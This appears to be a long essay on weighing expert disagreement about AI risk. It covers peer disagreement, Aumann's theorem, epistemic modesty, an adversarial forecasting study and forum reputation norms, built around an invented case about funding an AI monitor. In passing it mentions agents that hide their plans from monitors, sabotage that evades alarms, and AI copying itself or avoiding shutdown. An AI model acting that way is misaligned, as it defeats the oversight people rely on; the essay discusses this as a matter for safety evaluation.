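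Different training helps for a similar reason. Wright (2024) points out in *The Value of Independence between Experts* that ten identical experts who decide separately are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. A computer security specialist and a machine learning researcher will look for different faults. Wright still sees value in experts working together, because two people with different knowledge can sometimes rule out an explanation that neither could rule out alone. But each needs to use their own judgement before agreeing.

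Independence doesn't guarantee reliability. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered a proof that, other things being equal, agreement among experts is a better guide to the truth when the experts are more independent. Wright shows that the proof depends on assuming that close-knit and independent groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. Close-knit groups agree more often overall, so on that assumption all their extra agreement must be on false claims. If we assume the groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is false, the result reverses. So the officer still has to ask whether the eight know anything about monitors.

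Timing is easier to check. A supporter who published a favourable view before the researcher's endorsement can't have copied it, though both may have drawn on the same earlier source. The officer can ask anyone who spoke later what would have led them to disagree with the researcher. If they can't think of anything, they would probably have agreed whatever the evidence.

Suppose he learns that four of the eight cite only the researcher's endorsement, two analysed the same published trial, and one ran a trial with her own agents. Counting the researcher, the eight amount to about three separate sources. He should count the stranger's side just as strictly. If the stranger's only ally read the nine pages and accepted them without checking, the count is three against one, and the odds that the monitor works are (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is an 84% chance. If the ally reached the same conclusion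 from separate experiments, the count is three against two and the chance is 70%.

For larger questions, the officer can consult the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives reasons rather than a list of names. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England to review the research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. Some 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominate members of its advisory panel. The report describes where experts disagree and cites the studies behind its statements, so a reader can revise a conclusion when a newer study appears.

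The officer would do better to treat the report as one careful assessment than as 100 votes. Its contributors review much of the same literature, and Wright notes that committees that aim for consensus can pressure members to give way. The report also takes months to write, so it falls behind in a field that moves this fast. He can still use it to find evidence. For example, he can look up its discussion of agents that hide their plans, read the studies it cites, and check whether the researcher and the stranger have taken them into account.

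## Deciding what to believe when informed people still disagree

Suppose the officer has narrowed the field to two independent specialists who still disagree. Both have studied the same trial results, but one gives the monitor an 80% chance of working and the other gives it 40%. As far as he can tell, they are equal in knowledge, judgement and past record. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers, meaning they are equally well informed and equally able to judge the question. What should peers do when they learn that they disagree?

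### Three answers from philosophy

On the equal-weight view, each specialist should give the other's conclusion as much weight as her own, so both should move to about 60%. Christensen's example of two friends splitting a restaurant bill makes this view attractive. If the friends have been equally reliable at mental arithmetic in the past, and one gets $43 and the other $45, neither has any reason to assume the other made the mistake. They should treat the two figures as equally likely to be right until they can check.

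Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that we should give an equally good judge's view as much weight as our own, because any other policy leads to absurdity. He imagines two friends who judge horse races equally well but disagree about which horse won. If one could reasonably stay 70% confident in her own verdict, she would have some evidence that she is the better judge. After ten such disputes, she could conclude that she had probably been right about seven and her friend about three, even though nobody had checked any of the results.

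Elga also sets out two objections to his own view. Able people disagree about nearly every controversial question, so the view seems to require suspending judgement on all of them. And if 99 peers have studied a question, a person's own careful study counts for only a hundredth of the total, so she might as well take a poll. Elga replies to the first objection that people who disagree about something like abortion usually disagree about many related questions too. They therefore don't regard each other as equally reliable, and his view doesn't require them to give each other's opinions equal weight. This lets people keep their convictions, but only because the view no longer applies to the disputes where they most need guidance.

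Defenders of the steadfast view hold that a person can sometimes keep her opinion, or most of it, after learning that a peer disagrees. One of their arguments is that the same evidence may allow more than one reasonable credence. Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, describes two people who share all their evidence, one with a credence of 0.7 and the other with a slightly lower one. Each already thought the other's credence would be reasonable too, so it is hard to see why learning of the disagreement should oblige either of them to change. A defender of the equal weight view can reply that any body of evidence supports exactly one credence, but Kelly finds this less and less plausible as credences become more precise. His example is convincing for small gaps, but much less so when two specialists study the same trial and arrive at credences of 80% and 40%.

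Another steadfast argument is that at most one of the two has read the evidence correctly, and that person has no reason to abandon a correct reading. But the person who misread it feels just as sure.

Kelly proposes the total-evidence view, on which a reasonable credence depends on both the original evidence and the fact that a peer read it differently. He objects that equal weighting discards the original evidence. Suppose the trial results support a credence of 0.2, and two careless readers arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. Equal weighting would move both to 0.8, but it would be odd if learning of each other's credences made 0.8 reasonable. A defender can answer that the rule is meant to correct only for the disagreement, not for both readers' mistakes. Kelly's view is hard to fault in principle but hard to apply, because someone who has misread the evidence will also misjudge how strongly it supports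 her. It does give the two specialists a reason to review the trial results together before averaging their credences.

Views that recommend giving ground face a problem when the dispute is about how to respond to disagreement. Weatherson notes that the equal-weight view is itself a philosophical position that able philosophers reject, so anyone who follows it should lose confidence in it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that this refutes the fully general version. He recommends giving ground on many matters, but not on that question. This exception may look convenient, but it doesn't affect a dispute about a monitor.

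### Why AI risk is not like a restaurant bill

The two diners have the same numbers, use the same method, know each other's record at arithmetic and can settle the matter with a calculator. People who disagree about AI risk may have none of these advantages. Some start from the premise that the world usually changes slowly, others from the premise that a more intelligent species tends to displace a less intelligent one. They also disagree about whether to trust long theoretical arguments about the future or only trends and demonstrations, and they have no way to check the answer before it matters.

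People who disagree about AI safety also disagree about whether they are peers. A machine learning professor may think that safety researchers don't understand how models work, and they may think she has never read their arguments. Lackey observes in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that where disagreement is widespread, people often disagree just as much about the surrounding issues and about who the experts are.

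Christensen's variation on the restaurant case shows that an answer can be reason enough to discount the person who gives it. If a friend says that each diner owes $450, more than the whole bill, the others shouldn't move halfway towards $450. They should conclude that the friend is joking or has made a gross mistake. Some sceptics find a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe as implausible as the $450 answer, and some worried researchers think the same of a 0.1% chance. But the diners can all see that a share can't exceed the bill, while the two sides of the AI debate don't agree on any similar limit.

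### What Aumann proved

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to rule out lasting disagreement between rational people. If two people start with the same probabilities and revise them correctly as they learn different things, they can't have common knowledge that they now give some claim different probabilities. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

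A game shows how people can come to agree. Someone draws a number from 1 to 9 at random, and Ann and Ben consider the claim that it is 3 or 4. Ann learns only whether the number is 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it is 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows which groups of numbers the other can tell apart. Suppose the number is 1.

1. Ann knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so she gives the claim a probability of 1/3.
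2. Ben knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he says 1/2.
3. Ann now knows that the number is in 1–4, but she knew that already, so she says 1/3 again.
4. If the number had been 4, Ann would have worked this out from Ben's answer and said 1. Ben therefore rules out 4 and moves to 1/3.

They now agree, though neither has told the other what they learned. Ben adopted Ann's figure instead of one halfway between theirs, because her refusal to change it gave him information.

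To prove this in general, let C be everything that is common knowledge between them, and let Ann's probability be p and Ben's q. C divides exactly into the situations that Ann can tell apart, and the claim has probability p in each of them, so its probability given C is p. The same reasoning about Ben shows that this probability is also q, so p must equal q.

Real disputes don't meet the theorem's assumptions. People start with different probabilities, and no amount of shared evidence is guaranteed to remove the difference. They also make mistakes when revising their beliefs and don't always report those beliefs honestly. Step 4 also worked only because Ben knew exactly what Ann would have said if the number had been 4. An official who hears that a scientist puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10% has little idea what that scientist would have said given different evidence. So the theorem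 doesn't prove that either side of the AI debate is irrational or dishonest. Its practical lesson comes from Ann's second answer. When a capable person understands an argument and still isn't persuaded, that is some evidence against the argument.

### The case for following the experts

Epistemic modesty extends equal weighting from a single peer to everyone who knows the subject. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) defends a strong form of it. Lewis imagines two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who have heard all of each other's reasons for thinking that a tree is or isn't an oak. Adam ends up 80% confident that it is an oak, and Beatrice 40%. Oliver, an outsider who knows only these figures, should be 60% confident. Over thousands of such arguments, he would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by siding with either of them. Lewis concludes that Adam and Beatrice should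 also split the difference.

Lewis argues that Adam wastes nothing by setting aside what he has noticed about the leaves, because his 0.8 already includes it and using it again would count it twice. Averaging helps more when there are more people. If their guesses centre on the truth and their errors are independent, the average of 10 guesses has about a third of the error of a single guess, and the average of 100 has a tenth.

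Few disputes involve exact peers, so Lewis suggests estimating what an idealised group of experts would conclude. This means giving more weight to people with better judgement, correcting for known biases and discounting opinions that people have copied. As a rough rule, he advises finding the relevant experts, believing what they agree on, and having little confidence in any answer where they disagree. On this view, a person's own impression deserves no more weight than that of anyone else equally well informed.

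The rule works well on one of his examples. An introductory economics student may think the course proves that a minimum wage harms workers, because firms will dismiss anyone whose work is worth less than the minimum. But a poll found 38 US economists fairly evenly divided on whether a minimum wage would reduce employment among low-skilled workers. These economists all know the introductory argument, so they presumably also know something the student doesn't.

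Lewis would ask the student, "How are you better?" A student who claims to have new evidence can show it to the experts. If the experts hardly change their minds, the evidence was probably weaker than it looked.

Lewis accepts that deference can hold back discovery and lead people to count the same opinion twice. Suppose Beatrice and Charlie each start with an impression of 0.4, and Beatrice moves to 0.6 after hearing a colleague's 0.8. If Charlie then averages 0.8, 0.6 and his own 0.4, he gets 0.6, though the three original impressions average only 0.53. To avoid both problems, Lewis recommends keeping two separate records: your own impression, and what you believe after taking other people's views into account. A researcher can then spend years on a theory that looks right to her while accepting that it is probably wrong. He concedes that few people may be able to work that way, and that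 modesty offers only "a counsel of despair" when experts are hopelessly divided. Experts are nearly that divided on the largest questions about AI.

### Choosing the experts

Lewis and Habryka (2018) debated the policy at a conference in San Francisco. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, accepted much of the principle but expected people to apply it badly. He thought they would struggle to choose the experts, keep deferring after they had become the best-informed person on some narrow question, and set off information cascades. Lewis himself gave an example of the difficulty of choosing experts. Philosophers in general tend not to believe in God, but those who specialise in religion tend to believe, so people can get the answer they want by changing who counts as an expert.

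Lewis and Habryka agreed on a case from mathematics but disagreed on one from international politics. Lewis described someone who claimed to have disproved the continuum hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. Mathematicians have shown that the standard axioms can neither prove nor disprove it, so Lewis would dismiss the claim without reading the proof. Habryka agreed, because the methods of mathematics have worked repeatedly. He didn't think the same standard applied to international politics, and gave the example of whether Iraq had nuclear or chemical weapons before the 2003 war. If someone he didn't know well had searched the web for a while and concluded, against the CIA, that Iraq had none, he would have given that person perhaps a 20% or 30% chance of being right. Lewis would have given the search almost no weight, because many people had opinions on the question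 and some had studied it for years.

Habryka was more willing to rely on a friend whose reasoning he could see than on the analysts or professors, because he couldn't see how they had reached their views. He thinks simple habits, such as making a rough numerical estimate, greatly improve judgement and that many academics lack them. Lewis answered that a professor of Middle Eastern security would also give reasons if asked, and wondered how carefully Habryka had checked his friends' track records.

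Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of such weapons. This counts against deferring to the CIA, but a single success doesn't show that searching the web was a reliable method. The case also doesn't clearly count against modesty. United Nations inspectors worked in Iraq until shortly before the invasion and reported finding no such weapons, so a modest person who treated them as the experts would have doubted the CIA. The case best supports Habryka's complaint that the answer depends on which experts one picks.

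### Asking what the experts gain by being right

In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) uses incentives to judge when experts are likely to be wrong, and contrasts the stock market with the Bank of Japan. He wouldn't try to predict a 5% move in Microsoft's share price over the next two months, because thousands of clever people are looking for pricing errors, and whoever finds one can get rich by trading on it, which also corrects the price. He had also read economics bloggers who argued that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, costing the country trillions of dollars. The bank's governors earned no bonus when the economy grew, and no outsider could make a profit by correcting their policy, so a large mistake could last for years even if many economists had noticed it.

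The Bank of Japan changed course in 2013. Yudkowsky reports that Japan's real output, which had been falling, then grew by 2.3%. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, repeated the story as a case in which a blogger was right and the Bank was wrong. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, later checked Yudkowsky's account against official data and found that output had not been falling, apart from the drop in the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and he saw no significant change in the trend. Inflation also didn't settle at the Bank's 2% target in the following years. Barnett doesn't conclude that the Bank was wrong to create more money, and a defender of Yudkowsky could say that the Bank did too little to test the advice. But the figures don't show that an outsider had judged better than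 the Bank.

The example is a poor test of modesty. Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank too, so Yudkowsky was choosing between experts, which modest people also have to do.

Yudkowsky's other main example concerns his wife's severe winter depression. A small light box hadn't helped, but a trip to sunny Chile had, so he put up 130 bright bulbs at home for about $600. Her symptoms mostly disappeared that winter but partly returned the next, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. One patient with no comparison group can't show that the treatment works for other people. But even a small chance of success justified the cost, so Yudkowsky, or a thoroughly modest person, could have bought the bulbs without believing they would work.

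Experts' bad incentives are a reason to think they might be wrong, but don't establish that a particular critic is right. An official with bad incentives may still have the best available answer, and the critic's incentives may be worse. Yudkowsky himself warns in *Living in an inadequate world* that careless people will find a broken institution every time they look for one.

The record on AI doesn't settle the argument between him and Lewis. Anyone who deferred to superforecasters in 2022 badly underestimated AI progress. In a comment on his essay, Lewis credited Yudkowsky's circle with "one big win" on AI, though he thought poorly of its record elsewhere. But someone who had always deferred to Yudkowsky would once have expected world-destroying nanotechnology by 2010.

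The officer can ask who would gain from finding a flaw in the monitor. If nobody would, he can learn little from the absence of published attacks. The foundation could offer $100,000 to anyone whose test agent commits sabotage without setting off an alarm. If skilled people tried for three months and failed, he would have a much better reason to defer to those who trust the monitor.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

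When deference can't settle a dispute, the people in it can try to find out what divides them by looking for cruxes, which are disputed points where changing your mind would also change your conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute had reason to try this after few people changed their minds in its persuasion tournament.

In April and May 2023 the Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, which recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and proposed questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. Their main forecast was the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, roughly extinction or a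 collapse of civilisation.

| Group medians | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
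| Severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the medians don't show what experts in general think. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts, and the organisers found them through the effective altruism community and staff of the funder, Open Philanthropy.

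An outsider who wanted to split the difference would have to choose a method. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The midpoint in odds, found by multiplying the sceptics' odds by 14 and dividing the concerned group's odds by 14, is 1.7%. Either method fits the equal-weight view, but a funder might make quite different grants at 10% than at 1.7%.

Misunderstanding explains little of the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

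Informed people still disagree partly for a mathematical reason. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 20% and thinks dangerous abilities are as likely to be found as not. If finding none would lower her estimate to 10%, finding some must raise it to 30%, because the two possible estimates have to average 20%. The same constraint applies to the sceptic. If they agree on how likely the finding is, and she stays the more worried of the two whatever the result, they should expect the gap between their estimates to stay the same on average. They can expect the answer to bring them closer only if they also disagree about what it will be.

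The concerned participants' strongest cruxes were mostly about whether research on controlling AI would succeed, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many often-debated AI abilities were weak cruxes for both groups. The sceptics mostly gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations. However, people can disagree about what counts as a real demonstration, as Hinton and LeCun did over the Hugging Face break-in.

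Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. They may be deferring sensibly to those peers, or they may hold these views partly because their friends do.

### Which side has the long argument

Readers of the study disagreed about the sceptics' distrust of long arguments. One suggested that worried people need long arguments because they are predicting a break with history, while sceptics can point out that nothing like this has happened before. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it is wrong too. That is Ann's lesson from the number game, and it has some force. But the experts didn't change their minds after hearing the sceptics either, which is the same kind of evidence against the sceptics'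 arguments, though the experts may have more to lose by changing their minds.

The two sides may also count steps differently. The concerned group's summary of its position began with the point that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right". Suppose survival requires five independent things to go right, each with probability 0.9. The chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of disaster. A sceptic might instead think disaster requires five independent things to go wrong, each with probability 0.5, which makes its chance 0.5⁵, or 3%. Both calculations are correct, so the two sides need to discuss whether survival or disaster is the outcome that requires five separate steps.

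Surprisingly, the two groups agreed more closely about the next thousand years. Sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the dispute to timing, since the concerned group expects most of the danger before 2100 and the sceptics expect it to be spread over centuries. But the thousand-year question also covers more kinds of harm than the question about 2100, so the two results don't show how much of the agreement comes from the longer period and how much from the broader definition. Many participants also warned against trusting forecasts so far ahead very much.

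### Finding the dispute in what people say in public

Months of discussion are expensive, and most public figures wouldn't take part. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, often with AI researchers. A group of language models broke each guest's argument into premises and sorted them into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The models then compared the arguments of optimists and pessimists, including people who had never met, to find premises that contradicted each other.

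On existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about causes and 26% about forecasts, compared with the 29% and 11% expected if disagreements had followed the mix of premises people used. Another 19% were about current facts, half the expected share, and 11% were about values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. The pattern was different for AI companions, where guests also seemed to disagree about what counts as a real relationship, though that sample was too small to rule out chance.

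Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. But the sample includes only guests whom one host chose, and the 9,182 pairs on existential risk come from only 193 conclusions. Koçak and colleagues note that the Institute's collaboration also found more disputes about forecasts and causes than about morals. This is useful support from a different method, but the collaboration mostly asked for probabilities, so participants had less occasion to argue about values. Values would matter more if the question were how much economic growth to give up for a small reduction in risk.

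### Two techniques for a conversation

Double crux is a technique for two people who disagree, developed by the Center for Applied Rationality, a US nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. Each person lists their cruxes, which are claims that would change their view on the main question if they changed their mind about them. They compare lists until they find a crux they share, then discuss or test that claim instead of the main question.

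The renowned researcher and the stranger might begin by discussing whether agents learn to hide their plans when companies train them against the monitor. The stranger would support the monitor if they don't. The researcher might still support the project if they do, because she has already suggested keeping a second monitor out of the training. Her crux is whether companies would leave the second monitor alone when it starts to delay their products. If the stranger would also change sides on learning that companies would leave it alone, that is a double crux. A month of experiments on hidden plans would not have answered that question, and the officer might learn more from asking companies what they would agree to in a contract.

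The evidence that double crux works comes mainly from people who use it and like it. The adversarial collaboration gives a reason for caution, although it wasn't a trial of the technique. In it, 22 people spent weeks looking for cruxes and found none that would close much of the gap between their views. The technique may do better on a narrow question like the one about the monitor, which could be answered within months.

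The ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011, checks whether people understand a view they reject. Someone states the opposing case as persuasively as they can, and supporters of that case try to tell the statement from a real supporter's. The officer could use a simple version by having the researcher explain the stranger's argument aloud and then asking the stranger what the researcher got wrong. Doing this live is better because an AI model can now write a convincing summary for someone who has understood nothing.

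Passing the test shows that a person understands the other side, but the collaboration found that this doesn't necessarily bring the two sides closer. Even a good summary can leave out something important. One reader of the study noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position omitted its first point, that many things have to go right. Failing the test is more useful to an outsider, who can discount a rebuttal from someone who can't state the argument they are rebutting.

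People can also agree on what to do without settling their main dispute. *AI 2027* forecast superintelligence within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did. Late in 2025 the two groups of writers published a joint statement. They agreed that AI able to match people at nearly everything would not be a normal technology if it came soon, that it might not come this decade, and that nobody yet knew how to make such systems reliably share human goals. They also agreed that governments should build the capacity to follow what AI companies are doing, and that the companies should be more open. A joint statement leaves out whatever its signers couldn't agree on, and this one didn't reconcile their forecasts. The officer can look for similar agreement by asking the researcher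 and the stranger which conditions they would both attach to the grant, such as publishing every trial result and keeping the second monitor out of training.

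## Norms for discussing credibility on technical forums

Much of the public argument about AI safety takes place on three websites that run on largely the same software. LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is a forum about reasoning well that hosts a lot of discussion about AI. The Alignment Forum is for AI safety researchers, and the EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement. If the stranger in the invented case posted the nine pages on one of these sites, the site's rules about reputation would affect how many people read them.

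### How the forums treat reputation

In their guide for new users, LessWrong's moderators say the aim of a conversation is to find out what is true, and people should admit it when someone has convinced them. They prefer "a 1% chance or lower" to "extremely unlikely". They read everyone's first post or comment before it appears and are more likely to accept it if the writer has dealt with existing arguments on the subject. They set a higher standard for newcomers who write about AI because so many people now join to write about it. Rejected posts go on a public page without their authors' names, so anyone can check the moderators' decisions.

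Most of LessWrong's norms are unwritten. *Should LW have an official list of norms?* includes the argument that users would start checking posts against such a list and lose sight of whether a discussion was making progress. On the EA Forum, moderators often move a newcomer's first post off the front page because it breaks a norm the writer hadn't yet learned.

Readers vote for what they want to see more of and against what they want to see less of. The votes on a person's posts and comments add up to their karma, and people with more karma have more powerful votes. Readers cast a strong vote by holding the button down. LessWrong's *Vote strength* gives the scale, part of which is below.

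| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point | 1 point |
| 1,000 | 2 points | 6 points |
| 25,000 | 2 points | 10 points |
| 100,000 | 2 points | 13 points |
| 500,000 | 2 points | 16 points |

According to a commenter on that page, a new post automatically receives its author's strong upvote. A post by an author with 25,000 karma therefore starts with 10 points and a newcomer's post with 1, and posts with more points stay near the top of the front page longer.

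The same user recalled that LessWrong weighted votes partly so that waves of new members wouldn't swamp the site. EA Forum users disagree about the practice. In the discussion *Vote power should scale with karma*, one user objected that a veteran's strong vote counted for 8 points and a newcomer's for 2, since a couple of heavy downvotes can bury a reasonable comment. Another, who mostly agreed with the results, replied that weighted votes help keep moderation sustainable. *Revisiting the karma system* argues that giving extra votes to the people with the most karma multiplies any groupthink, because they are the most active and so probably also the most committed to the movement's beliefs.

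A vote weight of 16 would be hard to defend if votes were meant to judge whether a claim is true. Suppose that newcomers judge independently and are right 60% of the time. When sixteen of them agree, the likelihood ratio is (0.6/0.4)¹⁶, or about 657, and a single voter would have to be right 99.8% of the time to match it. The weights are easier to justify as a way of choosing who directs everyone's attention, so it is fair to use a high score to decide which posts to open, but the score is a poor reason to believe them.

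Votes also influence later votes. In one LessWrong thread, a reader cited a comment's score, 31 points from 15 votes, as a sign that others had found it valuable. Wei Dai, who wrote the comment, replied that someone had strongly upvoted it at the start. This had put it among the popular comments on the front page, where people may have voted for it without seeing the rest of the discussion.

On LessWrong and the EA Forum, readers can vote on whether they agree with a comment separately from upvoting or downvoting it. This lets them upvote an interesting argument for a conclusion they reject, or downvote a weak argument for a conclusion they share. LessWrong posts have no agreement vote, so a post's score doesn't show whether readers thought it was well argued or agreed with it.

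According to its *Welcome and FAQ*, the Alignment Forum has its own karma. Everything posted there also appears on LessWrong, and its members can promote LessWrong posts to it. The stranger could therefore reach the researchers' forum without any reputation there if one member read the nine pages and thought them good enough.

### Saying where an opinion came from

In 2016, when people asked TsviBT why he was working on decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent would choose, he gave the technical reason that a better theory would show what kinds of agent are possible, and so how people might set an AI's values. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), he wishes he had answered, "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and added that it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. He still thinks the technical reason was true and useful. But listeners who heard only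 that reason would have counted him as one more person persuaded by the arguments, when he was mostly passing on Yudkowsky's judgement.

TsviBT believes that many people did the same, and that as a result the field put too much into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly everything. He offers no measurements, and someone who thinks the technical research was worthwhile won't accept the example. His remedy, which doesn't depend on the example, is that people can go on deferring if they say so. A listener who hears "I think X, mainly because Yudkowsky thinks X" can examine Yudkowsky's reasons, or find out whether Yudkowsky thinks X at all. TsviBT would like people who expect AGI within a decade to do this too, so that he can criticise the few whose forecasts the others have adopted.

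He set out the practice in more detail in *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025). He thinks solving a problem oneself and showing the solution deserves the most respect, deferring openly deserves less, and deferring while pretending not to deserves the least. Someone challenged on a borrowed opinion can name the person they got it from and say, in effect, "Debate Carol. If you show that she's wrong, I'll change my mind." This works only if other people accept it as a respectable answer. Many don't, because they expect anyone who states a view to defend it or give it up.

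A commenter on the first essay also warned that if "I'm deferring to Carol" ended the conversation, the best argument for the belief would go untested. The commenter thought everyone benefits from hearing that argument when a belief is challenged, even if it isn't what convinced the person who holds it. TsviBT agreed that people should give both the cause of their belief and the best case they can make for it.

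He also asks people who adjust their probabilities towards other people's to publish both the adjusted and unadjusted figures. Publishing the unadjusted figure, or independent impression, helps prevent information cascades, but readers may then quote whichever number suits them. The independent impression can also be hard to recover, since someone who has read the same forum for five years may have no idea what they would have thought without reading it.

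Reasons are more useful to a reader than conclusions, and a likelihood ratio shows how much a reason should change the reader's estimate. Suppose a reader gives the monitor a 20% chance, and a specialist posts that she gives it 70%. The reader can't tell from her number alone how far to move. If she started at 50% and a new trial moved her to 70%, the trial has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which would take the reader from 20% to 37%. If she was already at 70% and the trial didn't change her estimate, it gives the reader no reason to move either. Writers also need to identify their evidence so that readers don't count the same trial twice. These ratios are usually guesses, however, and writing one as "7/3" can make it look like a measurement.

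Stating confidence as a probability has the same drawback, but it lets others score the writer's accuracy later. It also helps readers judge how strongly to challenge a claim, since a writer who says "60%" invites counterarguments more than one who says "clearly". But confident writers tend to gain followers, so a writer with an accurate "60%" may lose readers to a rival with an unjustified "99%".

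One of TsviBT's tools is especially practical for laypeople. Even if they can't follow a technical dispute, they can say what would make them stop relying on their chosen expert. TsviBT's example is whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. He couldn't assess a virologist's argument about the virus's genetics, but he would trust her less if he learned that her case contained visible errors or that her earlier plausible arguments had turned out wrong. The officer could likewise announce that he will stop deferring to the renowned researcher if she has misdescribed a published trial, which would give anyone who knows of such a mistake a reason to tell him.

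A researcher whom TsviBT had mentored replied that these tools fail when only one person uses them. People can know that they are deferring, dislike it, and continue because colleagues, funders and employers all reward it. Those who openly stop deferring have to defend their whole position to anyone who asks, while nobody expects this of people who agree with the group. If that is right, much of the solution has to come from funders. The officer could ask every applicant, including those who agree with the majority, which of their assumptions they have checked.

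### TsviBT and Wei Dai

The comment with 31 points was a reply to TsviBT's first essay. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about decision theory on LessWrong for many years, objected to its description of Yudkowsky as the best strategic thinker on the danger from AGI. Dai listed what he considered Yudkowsky's mistakes:

- He tried to win by building safe AI first, without enough concern that this would inspire others to build AI too.
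- He thought a small team could win that race while also carrying the burden of making its AI safe.
- He expected progress on hard problems, including decision theory, to come too quickly.
- He wrote so confidently that people deferred to him too much, and he didn't discourage them.
- He concentrated on AI takeover and neglected other ways in which AI could lead to disaster.

Dai said that these had seemed like obvious mistakes at the time and that he had publicly argued against them. He thought anyone planning a career in the field could have become an expert on such questions first.

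TsviBT answered that each question could take a whole career, and that a young person starting out could not master them all. He had told dozens of newcomers between 2016 and 2019 to stop trying so hard to defer. But he thought some deference was unavoidable, and his essay was about how to defer with less damage. He also thought it fairer to compare the field with what it would have been without Yudkowsky than with a perfect version of itself.

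Dai then said that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to the problem, but that people had wrongly deferred to him on which overall approach to take. TsviBT accepted that people had deferred too much, but took skill at explaining the background as strong evidence of skill at choosing an approach. Dai's distinction between the two skills is useful, since it resembles Richard Ngo's advice to rely on Yudkowsky for ideas more than for probabilities. But Dai's list doesn't establish it, because several of the items are still in dispute, including whether takeover is the main danger.

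By this point they were also arguing about what the essay meant. Dai thought TsviBT was justifying deference to Yudkowsky by calling him the best. TsviBT replied that he meant the opposite, that even deferring to the best person had gone badly. He accused Dai of inventing a position for him and keeping to it after several corrections. Dai conceded a misunderstanding but pointed to the essay's sentence, "We don't have to stop deferring, to avoid this correlated failure." He asked what had actually caused TsviBT and others to defer, suggesting youth, human nature, or a salary from an organisation Yudkowsky had founded. TsviBT called the question good but off-topic. He accepted the first two causes and said that being paid had made him feel more obliged not to defer. He then banned Dai from commenting on his posts, which LessWrong allows established users to do, for "grossly negligent reading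 comprehension". He later added a note that he no longer thought this description was fair.

A third reader tried to summarise the dispute, saying that TsviBT thought people had deferred too much, while Dai thought they had deferred to the wrong person. TsviBT pointed out that Dai had said people could have become experts themselves, which means deferring less, and the reader conceded the point. So TsviBT and Dai agreed that people had deferred too much to Yudkowsky on strategy. They disagreed about whether he was still the best person available, and whether a newcomer could have seen his mistakes.

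Dai had offered to look up his old posts, but nobody took him up on it. Publicly dated posts would have been the best evidence in the thread, because they would have shown whether he had identified the mistakes in advance and whether a newcomer could have followed his reasons. It would also have helped if each man had restated the other's position early on and asked whether he had it right. The misunderstanding that ended the discussion was about the essay's purpose, which its author was there to explain.

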